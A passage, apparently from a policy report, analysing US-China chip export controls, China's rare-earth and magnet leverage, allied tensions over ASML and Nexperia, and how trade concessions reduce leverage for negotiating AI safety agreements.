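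Such an agreement is difficult because the allies want different things. Reiners argues that European governments don't share Washington's interest in holding back Chinese AI, and that Europe benefits when Chinese models compete with closed American ones. American policy also looks inconsistent to the Dutch government, which faces pressure to give up ASML's sales to China while the US government lets Nvidia sell H200s there for a 25% charge. Chatham House says changes in US policy make it hard for supplier countries to plan.

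### Rare earths and magnets

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which are used to make very strong magnets. Electric cars, robots and the motors in chipmaking machines need these magnets. According to the International Energy Agency, China refined about 91% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and made 94% of the strongest type of magnet. Rhodium Group concludes that China could disrupt the manufacture of robots and self-driving vehicles in the United States and allied countries.

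China has used this position, and its hold on other minerals, in three rounds of a growing dispute.

| Period | American action | Chinese response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM and more chipmaking tools | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | China suspended the ban in November 2025 |
| April to July 2025 | Higher tariffs; a halt to sales of Nvidia's H20 | Licences for exports of seven rare earths and magnets | More magnet exports; the United States allowed H20 sales again |
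| September to November 2025 | Controls extended to companies at least half owned by restricted firms | Licences for five more rare earths and for foreign goods containing Chinese ones | Both sides suspended these new rules for a year |

Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the H20 decision was part of the deal on magnets. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for it, so the magnet deal doesn't fully explain the decision. But Bresnick, too, thinks fear of China's rare-earth controls pushed Washington into a truce over technology. The administration's decision not to blacklist DeepSeek in 2026, for fear of friction with Beijing, fits that account.

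China won these concessions partly because a magnet shortage hurts quickly. Its magnet exports in May 2025 were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week. A Chinese AI lab with too few chips, by contrast, trains smaller models or waits longer. So in a dispute that lasts months, Washington feels the pressure first, even if the chip controls do more damage over ten years.

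China's controls also hit European companies that had no part in the dispute. The Netherlands is especially exposed. After the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in September 2025, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and carmakers soon ran short of simple chips. The government suspended the order putting Nexperia under its control in November. Reiners expects Beijing to make an example of the Netherlands if ASML stops servicing Chinese machines. Under new Chinese decrees, foreign companies can also face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with another country's sanctions, so ASML could be forced to break either American or Chinese law.

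In July 2026, Beijing denounced the plan to add the American bills to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Replacing Chinese rare earths is slow, though easier than replacing EUV machines. Japan has been trying since 2010, when China cut shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute. Japan financed the Australian miner Lynas, reduced its use of the metals and stockpiled them. More than a decade later, it still got about 60% of its rare earths from China, down from about 90%.

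Current projects have more money. Lynas began separating dysprosium, which keeps magnets strong at high temperatures, in Malaysia in 2025. The Pentagon bought a stake in the American company MP Materials that July and guaranteed it a minimum price. MP plans to start up a plant in 2028 that would raise its capacity to 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year. Defence companies and toolmakers need small amounts and could probably get enough outside China by around 2030. Carmakers will probably wait until the early or middle 2030s, and new mines often take longer.

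Dassen's argument therefore applies to China's controls too, since they led the Pentagon to finance a competitor. But the effect can fade when supplies return. The American miner Molycorp reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California after the 2010 crisis, then went bankrupt in 2015 after prices collapsed. The price guarantee for MP, which now owns the mine, is meant to prevent a repeat. The domestic-purchase rule gives China's toolmakers similar protection, so relaxing American controls now would probably not stop their progress.

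### Leverage already spent on trade

A government that lifts a restriction in exchange for magnets or tariff revenue can no longer offer to lift it in exchange for safety tests. The United States has already traded away access to the H20 and H200 in this way. It could still attach safety conditions to newer chips, because China will want each generation that its own factories can't match. But every trade deal makes Beijing more likely to expect to trade minerals or market access for the next generation, and to treat a safety demand as an excuse to slow China down.

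Putting the controls into law would stop a president from trading them away for soybean purchases but, unless Congress wrote in an exception, would also prevent an offer to lift them in return for a safety agreement. Renewable licences for servicing ASML's machines would leave more room for such an offer than the ban on new sales would.

China could also use its leverage to block such an agreement, or to hold the United States to one. If each side could quickly hurt the other for cheating, both would have more reason to comply. Rhodium Group sees some chance of talks, because both governments fear models that can find and exploit software flaws. It also warns that this fear is increasing calls in Washington for tighter controls, and that Beijing is ready to respond with its own.
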